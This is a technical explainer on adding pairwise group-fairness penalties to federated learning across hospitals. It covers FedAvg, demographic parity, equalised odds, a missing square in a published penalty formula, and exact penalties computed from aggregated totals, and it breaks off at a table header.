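# Group-fairness penalties in federated learning across hospitals with different data

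## Background: training without pooling records, and measuring fairness between patient groups

Federated learning trains one prediction model on records held by several organisations, without any of them handing the records over. Each organisation trains the model on its own computers and sends out only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns a patient's details into a prediction. This suits hospitals because a good model may need more patients than one hospital sees, and privacy law (HIPAA in the United States, the GDPR in the European Union) makes it hard to copy patient records into one database.

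A model that predicts well on average may still do worse for women than for men, or for Black patients than for White patients. A group-fairness penalty is meant to reduce such gaps. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the loss, a number that measures prediction error. The penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows when the model scores comparable patients from two groups differently, so training has to balance prediction error against this difference in scores.

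Combining federated learning with fairness measurement is hard because the patients to compare may be in different hospitals, and the hospitals differ. Most of the work is still experimental. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 healthcare studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that only a few reported use in real clinics.

### One round of federated averaging

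The basic method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it at Google for training on mobile phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A central server coordinates training among participants, usually called clients, which keep their own data. In healthcare, a client is a hospital or similar institution or, more plainly, a site.

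One round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters, $w_t$, to the sites taking part.
2. Each site $k$ starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own records. It takes a small batch of patients, works out which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, moves the parameters a small step that way, and repeats, often going through all its records several times.
3. Each site sends its new parameters, $w_{t+1}^{k}$, back to the server. The records stay where they are.
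4. The server averages what it receives, giving each site a weight in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites, $n_k$ is the number of records at site $k$, and $n$ is the total number of records. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$, and training continues until the model stops improving.

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and that after local training their values for one parameter are 0.50, 0.20 and −0.40. The new shared value, weighted by record count, is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.40) = 0.32. The smallest hospital's value is negative, but it contributes only −0.04 to the sum. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, list this weighting as a possible source of unfairness: if the largest sites do not resemble the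 wider population, groups missing from those sites lose influence over the model.

If every site took a single step using all its records, averaging the results would be equivalent to taking one step on the pooled records. McMahan and colleagues let the sites take many steps between averages, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the local models drift apart during those steps, and the average of several good models may not be good. In one test, they trained two models to recognise handwritten digits, each on 600 images. The average of the two was bad when they started from different random parameters, but better than either model when they started from the same parameters, as in FedAvg. Both sets of images came from the same source, which makes averaging easier than it is across hospitals, where the data differ.

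Personalised federated learning gives each site its own version of the shared model, adapted to its own patients. Per-FedAvg, a widely used variant, trains the shared model to adapt quickly to local data. *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data* (2026) describes other methods that keep some layers of a neural network local or learn in what proportions to mix a shared model and a local one.

### Measuring a gap between groups

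The sensitive attribute $A$ is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups between which the model should be fair. It takes the values 0 and 1 for two groups. The true outcome $Y$ is 1 if the event happened, and the prediction $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the model predicts that it will. Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive prediction. Both measures below use the predictions that result from this threshold, whereas the pairwise penalty uses the scores themselves.

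Demographic parity requires the model to predict positive for the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The demographic parity difference is the distance between the two sides. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, makes the comparison separately for patients who had the outcome and patients who did not:

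$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

With $y=1$, this compares true positive rates, which clinicians call sensitivity: the share of patients with the outcome whom the model correctly flagged. With $y=0$, it compares false positive rates, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model wrongly flagged. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the two gaps. Fairlearn, a software package for measuring fairness, uses the larger gap by default but can also return the mean of the two, so readers may want to check which version a paper used.

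Here is an invented example with 100 patients.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 10 | 20 |
| Had the outcome, predicted positive | 6 | 16 |
| Did not have the outcome | 40 | 30 |
| Did not have the outcome, predicted positive | 4 | 6 |
| Share predicted positive | 10/50 = 0.20 | 22/50 = 0.44 |
| True positive rate | 6/10 = 0.60 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 4/40 = 0.10 | 6/30 = 0.20 |

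The demographic parity difference is 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24. The true positive rates are 0.20 apart and the false positive rates 0.10 apart, so the equalised odds difference is 0.20.

Some studies also report the smaller rate divided by the larger, which can change which gap looks bigger. For example, if two groups have true positive rates of 0.60 and 0.80 and false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the difference is larger for true positive rates (0.20 against 0.10), but the ratio shows a larger gap for false positive rates (0.50 against 0.75, where a lower ratio means a larger gap).

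The same table illustrates why Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity. A perfect model would predict positive for exactly the 10 women and 20 men who had the outcome. Its equalised odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would be 0.20 because the outcome is more common among the men. Hardt and colleagues also objected that a model can reach parity while predicting poorly for one group. The model in the table could do so by keeping its predictions for the men and picking 22 women at random. The researchers point out that something like this can happen unintentionally when the training data include few people from one group.

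For most clinical predictions, equalised odds is therefore the more sensible measure, but it has limits. A model that predicts negative for everyone has a gap of zero on both measures, so a gap means little without an accuracy figure. Equalised odds also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In *FairFML*, a study of cardiac arrest prediction, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that doctors more often fail to diagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) in Black patients. A model that reproduced those missed diagnoses would still score well on equalised odds.

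### Fair to hospitals, or fair to patients

Papers on federated learning use "fairness" for two different things. Site fairness means the model is about equally accurate at each hospital. Group fairness means it works about equally well for each group of patients. A model could be 85% accurate at each of two hospitals, and so meet the standard for site fairness, while missing twice as many sick women as sick men at both.

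Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) use these two terms in *FairFedMed*. Other papers call fairness between hospitals client, performance or system fairness, and fairness between patient groups demographic or algorithmic fairness. Titles often don't show which kind a paper studies. Salazar and colleagues found 231 works with "federated" and a fairness word in the title, but only 48 dealt specifically with group fairness. The split is more even in healthcare. Of the 38 studies that Mir and colleagues reviewed, 19 addressed fairness between sites and 22 addressed disparities between patient groups, with some doing both.

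In *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi review 121 papers and criticize several for not specifying whether they aim to protect institutions or people. In a hospital network, each client is an institution, but a bad prediction affects a patient. Fairness between hospitals can still help patients, especially when a patient group relies on a few hospitals where the shared model performs poorly.

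Anyone measuring group fairness also has to decide which patients to count. The local gap is the difference between groups among one hospital's patients, so a network of five hospitals has five local gaps. The network-wide gap, which many papers call global fairness, is the same difference measured over the patients of all the hospitals. Local and network-wide gaps can differ, so the hospitals have to choose which to reduce.

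### Three ways in which hospitals differ

The general name for differences between sites is heterogeneity. Papers also call such data "non-IID", short for "not independent and identically distributed".

The proportion of patients from each group often differs widely between hospitals. Akré, Chyn and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Local-Area Racial Segregation for Medicare Hospital Admissions*, compared the patients of 1,991 American hospitals with the population of the areas they serve, using records from Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. They found that 79.4% of the hospitals did not admit a representative proportion of Black patients. According to *Upstream Factors Associated With Hospitalization in Black- and Minority-Serving Hospitals*, 12% of hospitals accounted for half of all hospitalisations of Black Medicare patients in 2019. Hospitals that serve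 a disproportionate number of Black patients have less money and less access to specialised care, and their patients generally fare worse, but racial differences in outcomes within these hospitals are smaller or not significant. Part of the disparity is therefore between hospitals and cannot be detected from one hospital's records.

Outcome rates differ between hospitals too. In *Variations in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Resuscitation Performance and Outcomes in Ohio*, survival ranged from 8.1% to 19.0% across receiving hospitals. Some of that spread is probably chance, since the study marks only one hospital as above the mean. *Updated trends in the outcomes of out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrest from 2017–2021* shows a sharper contrast among 2,819 patients at three hospitals. Neurological outcomes were good in 12% of cases at a university medical centre, 4% at a smaller urban hospital and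 2% at a rural one.

With a difference of this kind, the same patient details can imply different chances of recovery at different hospitals. If patients who recover have the same mix of characteristics at every hospital, and so do patients who do not, then by Bayes' rule the odds of recovery for identical patients at two hospitals differ by the ratio of the hospitals' overall odds. For the university and rural hospitals, that ratio is (0.12/0.88) / (0.02/0.98), or nearly seven. A patient with a 30% chance of recovery at the university hospital would have about a 6% chance at the rural one, but a shared model without the hospital as an input must give both the same prediction.

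The relation between features and outcome can also differ for other reasons. *Global Layers* (2023) gives the example of hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, where the same patient counts as ill at one and healthy at another. It calls this case concept drift, while *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, calls it concept shift and uses "concept drift" for something else. It is safer to look for the formula, $P(y \mid x)$ varying between sites, than to rely on the name. Here $x$ stands for the patient's features.

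What training can achieve depends on how the hospitals' data differ. If only the mix of patients varies and $P(y \mid x)$ is the same everywhere, one shared model can in principle suit every hospital. If the same features go with different outcomes at different hospitals, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that some form of personalisation may be essential. Real networks probably mix all of these differences, whereas most simulated experiments up to 2019 varied only the outcome rates.

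### Why one hospital is often not enough

Because hospitals' data differ in so many ways, a hospital might reasonably prefer to train a model alone, but it often has too few patients in the smaller group to do so.

*A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* works through an example of predicting acute kidney injury from a Boston hospital's intensive care records. The standard formula gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. About 17% of all patients developed the injury. At that rate, the 13 Asian patients would include about two cases, and a true positive rate calculated from two cases can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

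Whether such small numbers also harm training depends on whether the model uses ethnicity as a predictor. If it does, the recommended minimum rises to 795 patients, and the uncertainty about an individual's risk is still about twice as large for Asian patients as for White patients. If it doesn't, the uncertainty is about the same for both groups. Small numbers make testing less reliable in both cases. The full dataset of 20,413 patients, including 508 Asian patients, largely removes the concern, but few hospitals have that many intensive care records.

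A recent trial at a large children's hospital had the same difficulty. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a warning system for sudden deterioration in intensive care for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. There were 99 eligible emergencies among 1,005 patients. The system caught 83% of those among White patients (confidence interval 72% to 93%) and 57% of those among Black patients (33% to 81%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .07). Tweedy and colleagues write that the system "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups", which is too generous. The gap of 26 percentage points is large, and the hospital had too few emergencies to tell whether it was real, as they acknowledge.

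Joining a network gives a hospital more patients from the smaller group to learn from and test on, but it does not make the model treat the groups alike. FedAvg minimises the average error over all records, so a small group has little effect on the result. In *FairFML*, Li and colleagues cite evidence that models trained with standard federated methods stay about as unfair as models from a single site, so they add a penalty to the loss.

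## Choosing the penalty: what the pairwise term measures

The penalty in Li and colleagues' *FairFML* comes from *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017), by Berk, Heidari and colleagues. They compare people in cross pairs, with one person from each group. A cross pair is similar if both people had the same outcome, and a fair model should give them about the same score. The penalty leaves out pairs with different outcomes, such as a woman who recovered and a man who did not, because their scores should differ.

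Li and colleagues predict outcomes with logistic regression. The score is a weighted sum of the patient's features, $s = w \cdot x$, where the parameters $w$ are the weights. A score of 0 corresponds to a predicted chance of 50%, and a score of −2 to about 12%. Training minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda f(w)$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $f$ is the fairness penalty, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The sensitive attribute does not have to be one of the features. Training can use it only to sort patients into groups, and then nobody needs to enter a patient's sex or race to get a prediction.

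### Three ways to add up the differences

Berk and colleagues propose three versions of $f$. In each, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $i$ runs over group 1 and $j$ over group 2. The factor $d(y_i, y_j)$ weights each pair of patients. For a binary outcome, it is 1 if both patients had the same outcome and 0 otherwise. For a numerical outcome, such as length of stay, Berk and colleagues make it fall gradually as the difference between the outcomes grows, so a pair whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart gets 37% of the weight of a pair with equal outcomes.

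The individual penalty squares each pair's difference and then averages:

$$f_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

The group penalty averages first and squares the result:

$$f_{\text{group}} = \left(\frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)\right)^2$$

The hybrid penalty does the same separately for each outcome $y$. Here $n_{1y}$ and $n_{2y}$ are the numbers of patients in the two groups who had that outcome:

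$$f_{\text{hyb}} = \sum_{y}\left(\frac{1}{n_{1y} n_{2y}}\sum_{i,j:\; y_i=y_j=y} (s_i - s_j)\right)^2$$

In a group of four patients who all recovered, two women have scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and two men have scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The four differences, woman minus man, are −0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to zero, so the group and hybrid penalties are both zero. The individual penalty squares each difference before averaging, so the differences don't cancel and the penalty is 0.10.

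The group penalty also lets differences cancel between outcomes. If a model scores women too low among patients who recovered and too high among those who did not, the two errors offset each other. The hybrid penalty prevents this by squaring the average difference for each outcome before adding the results. Berk and colleagues mention that the hybrid penalty's two terms can have different weights, which would suit a hospital more concerned about missed cases than false alarms.

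Much of what the individual penalty measures has nothing to do with differences between groups, so it is not simply the strictest of the three. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) splits the average squared difference for one outcome into two parts, the squared gap between the groups' mean scores and the variance of the difference. For two patients drawn independently, the second part is the sum of the variances within each group. In the example above, the two means are equal, so the whole 0.10 comes from variance within the groups, 0.09 among the women and 0.01 among the men.

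Patients who recovered did not all have the same chance of recovering, so a spread of predictions among patients with the same outcome is often useful in a clinic. The individual penalty pushes the model to flatten that spread. Do and colleagues accept this because the penalty gives a guarantee. In logistic regression, the squared gap between the groups' mean predicted chances, for a given outcome, is at most one sixteenth of the average squared score difference. The group and hybrid penalties give no such guarantee. However, in Berk and colleagues' tests on six non-medical datasets, the individual penalty generally had a higher "price of fairness", their measure of lost accuracy. Scutari's *fairml* package for R includes an adapted version of the individual penalty.

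If the factor $d$ is 1 for every cross pair, whatever the outcomes, the group penalty becomes the squared gap between the two groups' overall mean scores. This is the counterpart of demographic parity for scores, and it has the same drawback when outcome rates differ between the groups. Counting only similar pairs avoids this. The members of a similar pair have the same outcome, so a model whose scores equalled the outcomes would have a penalty of zero.

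### Why training can handle these penalties, and what happens as the weight grows

All three penalties are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on a penalty's graph never passes below the graph. The score $w \cdot x$ is linear in the parameters, so each difference $s_i - s_j$ is too. The square of a linear function is convex, and so is a sum of such squares with non-negative weights. The usual loss for logistic regression is also convex, so the sum of the loss and the penalty is convex, and any minimum that training reaches is as low as any other.

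The convexity argument depends on using the raw score. Do and colleagues note that the squared gap between mean predicted probabilities, which is closer to what a clinician sees, is not convex in general. The argument also fails for neural networks, whose scores are not linear in their parameters. Li and colleagues present their method as suitable for deep networks too, and the penalty can be computed for them, but without a guarantee of a single best solution.

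None of the penalties can fall below zero, and a model that gives everyone the same score reaches zero on all three, since every difference vanishes. Berk and colleagues conclude that as $\lambda$ grows, training moves from an accurate but unfair model to a constant one. For the individual penalty this is right, as long as the features vary among patients with the same outcome. For the group penalty the conclusion is too strong. With a linear score, the penalty can be written as

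$$f_{\text{group}} = (v \cdot w)^2$$

where $v$ is a fixed list of numbers, one per feature, that records how far the two groups' average features differ within each outcome. The penalty is zero for every $w$ with $v \cdot w = 0$. In a model with seven features, like the one in *FairFML*, that condition removes one degree of freedom and leaves six. The hybrid penalty removes at most two. A very large $\lambda$ therefore still allows a useful model, and may also allow an unfair one.

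### What a rare outcome does to the group penalty

With a two-valued outcome, the sum over pairs simplifies. Write $\bar{s}_{1y}$ and $\bar{s}_{2y}$ for the mean scores of the patients with outcome $y$ in the two groups, and $\Delta_y = \bar{s}_{1y} - \bar{s}_{2y}$ for the gap between them. Each patient in group 1 with outcome $y$ appears in $n_{2y}$ similar pairs, and each such patient in group 2 appears in $n_{1y}$. The differences for that outcome therefore add up to

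$$n_{2y}\,(n_{1y}\bar{s}_{1y}) - n_{1y}\,(n_{2y}\bar{s}_{2y}) = n_{1y} n_{2y}\,\Delta_y$$

and the two penalties become

$$f_{\text{group}} = \left(\sum_y \frac{n_{1y} n_{2y}}{n_1 n_2}\,\Delta_y\right)^2, \qquad f_{\text{hyb}} = \sum_y \Delta_y^2$$

The group penalty weights the gap for each outcome by the share of group 1 with that outcome times the share of group 2 with it. If 10% of each group has the outcome, the weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

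Suppose a network has 400 women and 600 men, and 10% of each group had a good outcome. The women's mean score is 0.50 below the men's among patients with a good outcome and 0.02 below among the rest.

| | Good outcome | Poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 360 |
| Men | 60 | 540 |
| Gap in mean score, women minus men | −0.50 | −0.02 |
| Weight in the group penalty | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Weight × gap | −0.0050 | −0.0162 |

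A gap of −0.50 is large. If a man's predicted chance of a good outcome is 30%, a woman who scores 0.50 lower has a predicted chance of about 21%. Yet the weighted gaps add up to only −0.0212, and the group penalty is the square of that, about 0.00045. The hybrid penalty is 0.50² + 0.02², or about 0.25.

The group penalty is small here, but a larger $\lambda$ could make up for that. The bigger problem is that the penalty rewards closing the trivial gap more than the serious one. Removing the gap of 0.02 would lower the penalty from 0.00045 to 0.000025, while removing the gap of 0.50 would lower it only to 0.00026. Training can even bring the penalty to zero without fixing much. Raising every woman's score by 0.026 would leave gaps of −0.474 and +0.006, whose weighted sum is zero.

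Only the gap among patients with a good outcome affects the true positive rate. When that outcome is rare, the group penalty has almost no effect on this gap. These patients also have little weight in the ordinary prediction loss, but they have even less in the penalty, because they are 10% of the patients and only about 1% of the similar pairs.

The example is close to the real data in *FairFML*, where 10.7% of the 7,425 cardiac arrest patients had a good neurological outcome and 59.4% were men. Li and colleagues divided these patients into simulated sites, where the share with a good outcome ranged from 7.5% to 12.6%. If men and women at each site had the same rate of good outcomes, the gap among patients with poor outcomes had about 150 times the weight of the gap among those with good outcomes at the 7.5% site, and about 48 times at the 12.6% site. The same formula with the same $\lambda$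 would then balance the two gaps differently at different hospitals.

For a rare outcome, the hybrid penalty is the better starting point, but it is unreliable in small samples. If scores within each group and outcome have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between 40 women and 60 men has a standard error of 0.20, so a gap of 0.50 is unlikely to be due to chance. At a hospital with a tenth as many patients, the standard error for 4 women and 6 men is 0.65, and the hybrid penalty would often push the model to correct a difference that arose by chance. If no woman at the hospital had a good outcome, the formula divides by zero, so the software needs a rule for that case. The group penalty avoids both problems only because it gives such gaps little or no weight.

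Another remedy is to change the training data. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a pairwise penalty with oversampling in a method called FedIDA. Each site creates artificial patients by adding small random changes to the features of real ones, and drops some patients from the larger categories, until every combination of group and outcome has the same number of patients. The aim is to help the model learn from rare combinations, but this also changes the weights in the penalty. With equal numbers, both weights are 0.25 and the group penalty in the example rises from 0.00045 to about 0.017, although gaps of opposite sign can still cancel.

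### The missing square

Li and colleagues describe their penalty as consistent with Berk and colleagues' group penalty, but the formula they print has no square:

$$f = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2}\sum_{i,j} d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)$$

The missing square looks like a slip, but it would change what training does. The squared penalty is lowest when the weighted gap is zero, while the unsquared term has no minimum and keeps falling as group 1's scores drop relative to group 2's.

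In the example, if women are group 1, the printed term equals −0.0212. A negative penalty lowers the total loss, so scoring women even lower would reduce the loss further. If men are group 1, the term is +0.0212, and training would at first narrow the gap. But the penalty would keep falling past parity, as men's scores dropped below women's. The paper does not specify which sex is group 1.

Other parts of the loss limit this effect. Prediction error rises if the scores become extreme, and Li and colleagues also add a standard term, $\gamma \lVert w \rVert^2$, that keeps the parameters small. The model therefore settles at some point, but nothing ensures that it treats the groups equally there. It may still be fairer than the model without a penalty, for instance if group 1 starts with the higher scores and $\lambda$ is modest. An improvement in the fairness figures therefore does not prove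 that the software used the square.

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, argue that a one-sided term can be enough when the aim is to protect one particular group. Their term is the largest one-sided gap in positive predictions over all possible thresholds. It cannot be negative, because at a high enough threshold nobody is predicted positive and the gap is zero, so overshooting cannot push the penalty below zero. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) limits the gap in both directions with two constraints of opposite sign. Squaring the gap or taking its absolute value does the same in a single term.

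Wu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *FairFML*, extend the printed formula to any number of groups, again without a square:

$$f = \frac{1}{\sum_{k \neq k'} n_k n_{k'}}\sum_{k \neq k'}\;\sum_{i \in D_k,\; j \in D_{k'}} d(y_i,y_j)\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $D_k$ is the set of patients in group $k$. Read literally, the sum over $k \neq k'$ includes each pair of groups twice, once in each order. A Black woman and a White man contribute $s_i - s_j$ the first time and $s_j - s_i$ the second, so the terms cancel and the penalty is zero for every model. Squaring the total would still give zero.

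Counting each pair of groups once avoids this, but the total then depends on how someone numbered the groups. With three groups of equal size, the same outcome rates and mean scores $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$, the sum is proportional to

$$(m_1 - m_2) + (m_1 - m_3) + (m_2 - m_3) = 2(m_1 - m_3)$$

Group 2 no longer appears in the penalty, so the model could treat it in any way without changing the penalty's value. Squaring the gap for each pair of groups and then adding the squares fixes this. Do and colleagues define their measure of disparity this way, with one squared term for every pair of groups and every outcome.

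The software may compute something other than the printed formulas, and in FedIDA it probably does. When Wu and colleagues tested the penalty without oversampling, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.174 with no penalty to 0.156 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.139 at $\lambda = 3$. A term that is always zero could not cause that drop, although their procedure also adjusts $\gamma$, which could explain part of it. Still, the missing square does not look like a misprint in a single line, because Wu and colleagues argue that their penalty is convex as a weighted sum of "linear terms", which describes the formula without the square. Li and colleagues also claim convexity for *FairFML*, but that does not show whether its penalty is squared, since a linear function and its square are both convex.

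The pseudocode in both papers calls the penalty only $f$, so the answer has to come from the code, which both papers place on GitHub. The later conference version of *FairFML* (Li and colleagues, 2025) is only two pages long. Anyone reusing either method should find the line that computes the penalty and check whether it squares the average, and at what stage. Another way to check, without reading the code, is to swap the labels of the two groups and train again from the same starting point. The swap changes nothing if the average is squared, but otherwise it makes the penalty push the scores the opposite way.

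The answer also affects how to read the penalty weights in these papers. In the worked example, the unsquared term's gradient is about 24 times as large as the squared term's at the same $\lambda$. The final $\lambda$ values of 1 to 3 in *FairFML* would therefore give a strong penalty if the term is unsquared, but possibly a very weak one if it is squared.

### Equal mean scores can go with unequal decisions

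Even when squared correctly, the penalty compares groups' average scores, so it does not measure the gaps that fairness studies report, which are differences in the share of patients scoring above a threshold.

Suppose all the women who recovered have a score of −2 (a 12% predicted chance). Among the men who recovered, half have a score of 0 (a 50% chance) and half a score of −4 (a 2% chance). Both groups have a mean score of −2, so these patients add nothing to the group or hybrid penalty. If the hospital counts a predicted chance above 30% as positive, the true positive rate is 0 for women and 0.5 for men. If it lowers the threshold to 10%, the rate is 1 for women and still 0.5 for men. The gap is 50 percentage points in both cases and changes direction with the threshold, but the penalty stays at zero. Real scores rarely follow such a simple pattern, but groups often differ in how widely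 their scores spread.

The penalty depends only on differences between scores, so the threshold has no effect on it. Adding 1 to every patient's score would change who is above the threshold but not the penalty. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) notes that the threshold also drops out of the formula for a closely related constraint on the groups' mean scores.

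Training on the thresholded predictions would be more direct but much harder. A small change in the parameters usually moves no patient across the threshold, so the gap stays the same and gives no direction for the next update. When a patient does cross, the gap jumps. Deza and colleagues show that finding the best model is NP-hard even with a single threshold and prediction error ignored, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

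Researchers therefore replace the jump with a smoother function. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the simplest replacement, which uses the raw score in place of the yes-or-no prediction. The pairwise penalties do much the same for pairs of patients. As a result, a patient whose score is far from the threshold can strongly influence the penalty, even though no small change in the model would alter that patient's prediction. Deza and colleagues cite work showing that convex approximations of this kind can be too loose to produce fair models.

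Their own solution keeps the exact count. They add a yes-or-no variable for each patient at each of several thresholds and search for the best combination, with shortcuts for larger datasets. In their experiments, the results were competitive with those of the best existing methods, and training took much less time. The formulation assumes a single training set containing every patient, which hospitals in a federated network do not have.

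For those hospitals, a penalty on scores remains the practical choice. The thresholded gaps have to be measured after training, and this should be done at the threshold at which clinicians will act. A model that looks fair at a predicted chance of 50% may not be fair at 10%, and clinicians may well use the lower threshold for an outcome that only one patient in ten has.

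## Computing the penalty when records stay at each hospital

The pairwise penalty compares the scores of women and men who had the same outcome. In a federated network, the two patients in a pair are often at different hospitals, so neither hospital can calculate the difference in their scores alone. Each hospital can instead penalise only the pairs among its own patients, or the hospitals can exchange totals that give the exact penalty for the whole network. They can also exchange samples of scores, which allows a stricter comparison of the groups.

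### Penalising only the pairs within each hospital

Li and colleagues keep the rounds of FedAvg and change only the loss that each site minimises:

```
repeat for 10 rounds:
    server sends the parameters w to every site
    each site k, starting from w:
        for each batch of 128 of its own patients:
            loss = prediction error on the batch
                   + lambda * penalty over similar cross pairs in the batch
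                   + gamma * ||w||^2
            move w a small step that lowers the loss
        send the new parameters w_k to the server
    server sets w to the average of the w_k
```

Only parameters cross the network, so the penalty adds no communication. The last line of the pseudocode differs slightly from FedAvg because it gives every site the same weight, regardless of its number of records. A small hospital's penalty therefore counts as much as a large one's.

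The drawback is that most pairs drop out. A site with $n_{1k}$ patients from group 1 and $n_{2k}$ from group 2 has $n_{1k} n_{2k}$ cross pairs. Together, the sites cover this share of all cross pairs in the network:

$$\frac{\sum_k n_{1k}\, n_{2k}}{n_1 n_2}$$

If the $K$ sites are identical, each has $1/K$ of each group, so together they cover $K \times (1/K)^2 = 1/K$ of the cross pairs. The simulated sites in *FairFML* come close to this because they have similar proportions of men and women. When Li and colleagues split the patients by race, four sites cover 26% of the cross pairs and six sites cover 17%. A site with patients from only one group has no cross pairs and trains on prediction error alone.

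A low share does little harm if the hospitals are alike, because the pairs within hospitals are then a good sample of all pairs. It matters when the two groups tend to go to different hospitals. Suppose one hospital has 80 women and 20 men, and another has 20 women and 80 men. Only 32% of the pairs of a woman and a man are within one hospital. If patients at the first hospital tend to score lower, women will score lower than men across the network, but most of that difference is in the other 68% of pairs, which neither hospital can compare using its own records.

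Small batches also make the gap between groups hard to estimate. About 11% of patients in *FairFML* had a good outcome. If that rate was the same for both sexes, a batch of 128 has on average 8.1 men and 5.6 women with a good outcome. They form about 45 pairs of a man and a woman, compared with about 3,100 such pairs among patients with a poor outcome. If scores within each group and outcome have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap in mean score between so few men and women has a standard error of about 0.55, which is larger than a serious true gap of 0.50.

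Noise in the gap raises a squared penalty by the variance of the noise on average, and averaging over many batches doesn't remove this excess. Here the noise adds about 0.30 to the hybrid penalty, more than the 0.25 that a true gap of 0.50 contributes. Training can reduce the added part by flattening scores among patients with the same group and outcome, which is also the harmful side effect of the individual penalty. For the group penalty, the noise adds about 0.02, roughly 50 times the penalty of 0.00045 in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. An unsquared term doesn't have this bias, because positive and negative errors cancel over many batches.

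A logistic regression with seven features is small enough for each site to compute the penalty on all its records at every step. Doing so would remove most of the noise but would not restore the missing pairs.

A shared model may also be unable to satisfy every hospital's local penalty without losing accuracy. Lei, Gong and colleagues (2025) prove this for demographic parity in *pFedFair*. Even if the same features and group lead to the same outcome everywhere, the most accurate model that meets parity can differ between sites whose majority groups differ. They therefore train a shared model mainly for accuracy and let each site fit its own fairer version close to it. The conflict need not arise for a penalty on similar pairs. In their setting, a patient's features and group fully determine the outcome, so a perfect model would satisfy equalised odds at every site.

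### Getting the exact penalty from totals

The hospitals can recover the missing pairs without comparing any two patients directly. The simplified formulas for the group and hybrid penalties use only the number of patients and their mean score for each of the four combinations of group and outcome. Both are easy to combine across hospitals.

Let $n_{gyk}$ be the number of patients at site $k$ in group $g$ with outcome $y$, and let $T_{gyk}$ be the sum of their scores. Each site sends four counts and four sums. The server adds them up:

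$$n_{gy} = \sum_k n_{gyk}, \qquad \bar{s}_{gy} = \frac{\sum_k T_{gyk}}{n_{gy}}$$

It uses these to compute the gap $\Delta_y$ for each outcome, then puts the gaps into the formulas. This gives the same result as pooling the records and going through every pair.

Training needs the penalty at every step, and the scores change whenever the parameters do. With a linear score, the hospitals can still manage with a single exchange. The sum of the scores in a cell is $T_{gyk} = w \cdot X_{gyk}$, where $X_{gyk}$ is the sum of the patients' features, and those sums never change. The gap for outcome $y$ is therefore

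$$\Delta_y = w \cdot u_y, \qquad u_y = \frac{\sum_k X_{1yk}}{n_{1y}} - \frac{\sum_k X_{2yk}}{n_{2y}}$$

and the penalties are

$$f_{\text{group}} = (w \cdot v)^2 \;\text{ with }\; v = \sum_y \frac{n_{1y} n_{2y}}{n_1 n_2}\, u_y, \qquad f_{\text{hyb}} = \sum_y (w \cdot u_y)^2$$

The procedure, here for the group penalty, is short:

```
once, before training:
    each site sends the count and the feature sums for its four cells
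    server adds them up, computes v and sends it to every site
every round:
    run FedAvg, with this loss at each site:
        prediction error + lambda * (w . v)^2
```

For the hybrid penalty, the server sends $u_0$ and $u_1$ instead of $v$.

The penalty is exact at every step. Small batches add no noise to it, because it no longer depends on which patients are in the batch. It is also the same function at every site, so the server's weighting of the sites doesn't change it. If a hospital misses a round, its patients still count toward the penalty, and a hospital that treats only women also contributes to it.

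In this invented example, two hospitals have 100 patients each. The two features are age, measured in decades above 65, and whether the patient's initial heart rhythm was shockable (treatable with a defibrillator). For each cell, a hospital sends the number of patients, the sum of their ages on this scale and the number with a shockable rhythm.

| | Hospital A: patients | Age sum | Shockable | Hospital B: patients | Age sum | Shockable | Network: mean age | Share shockable |
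|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
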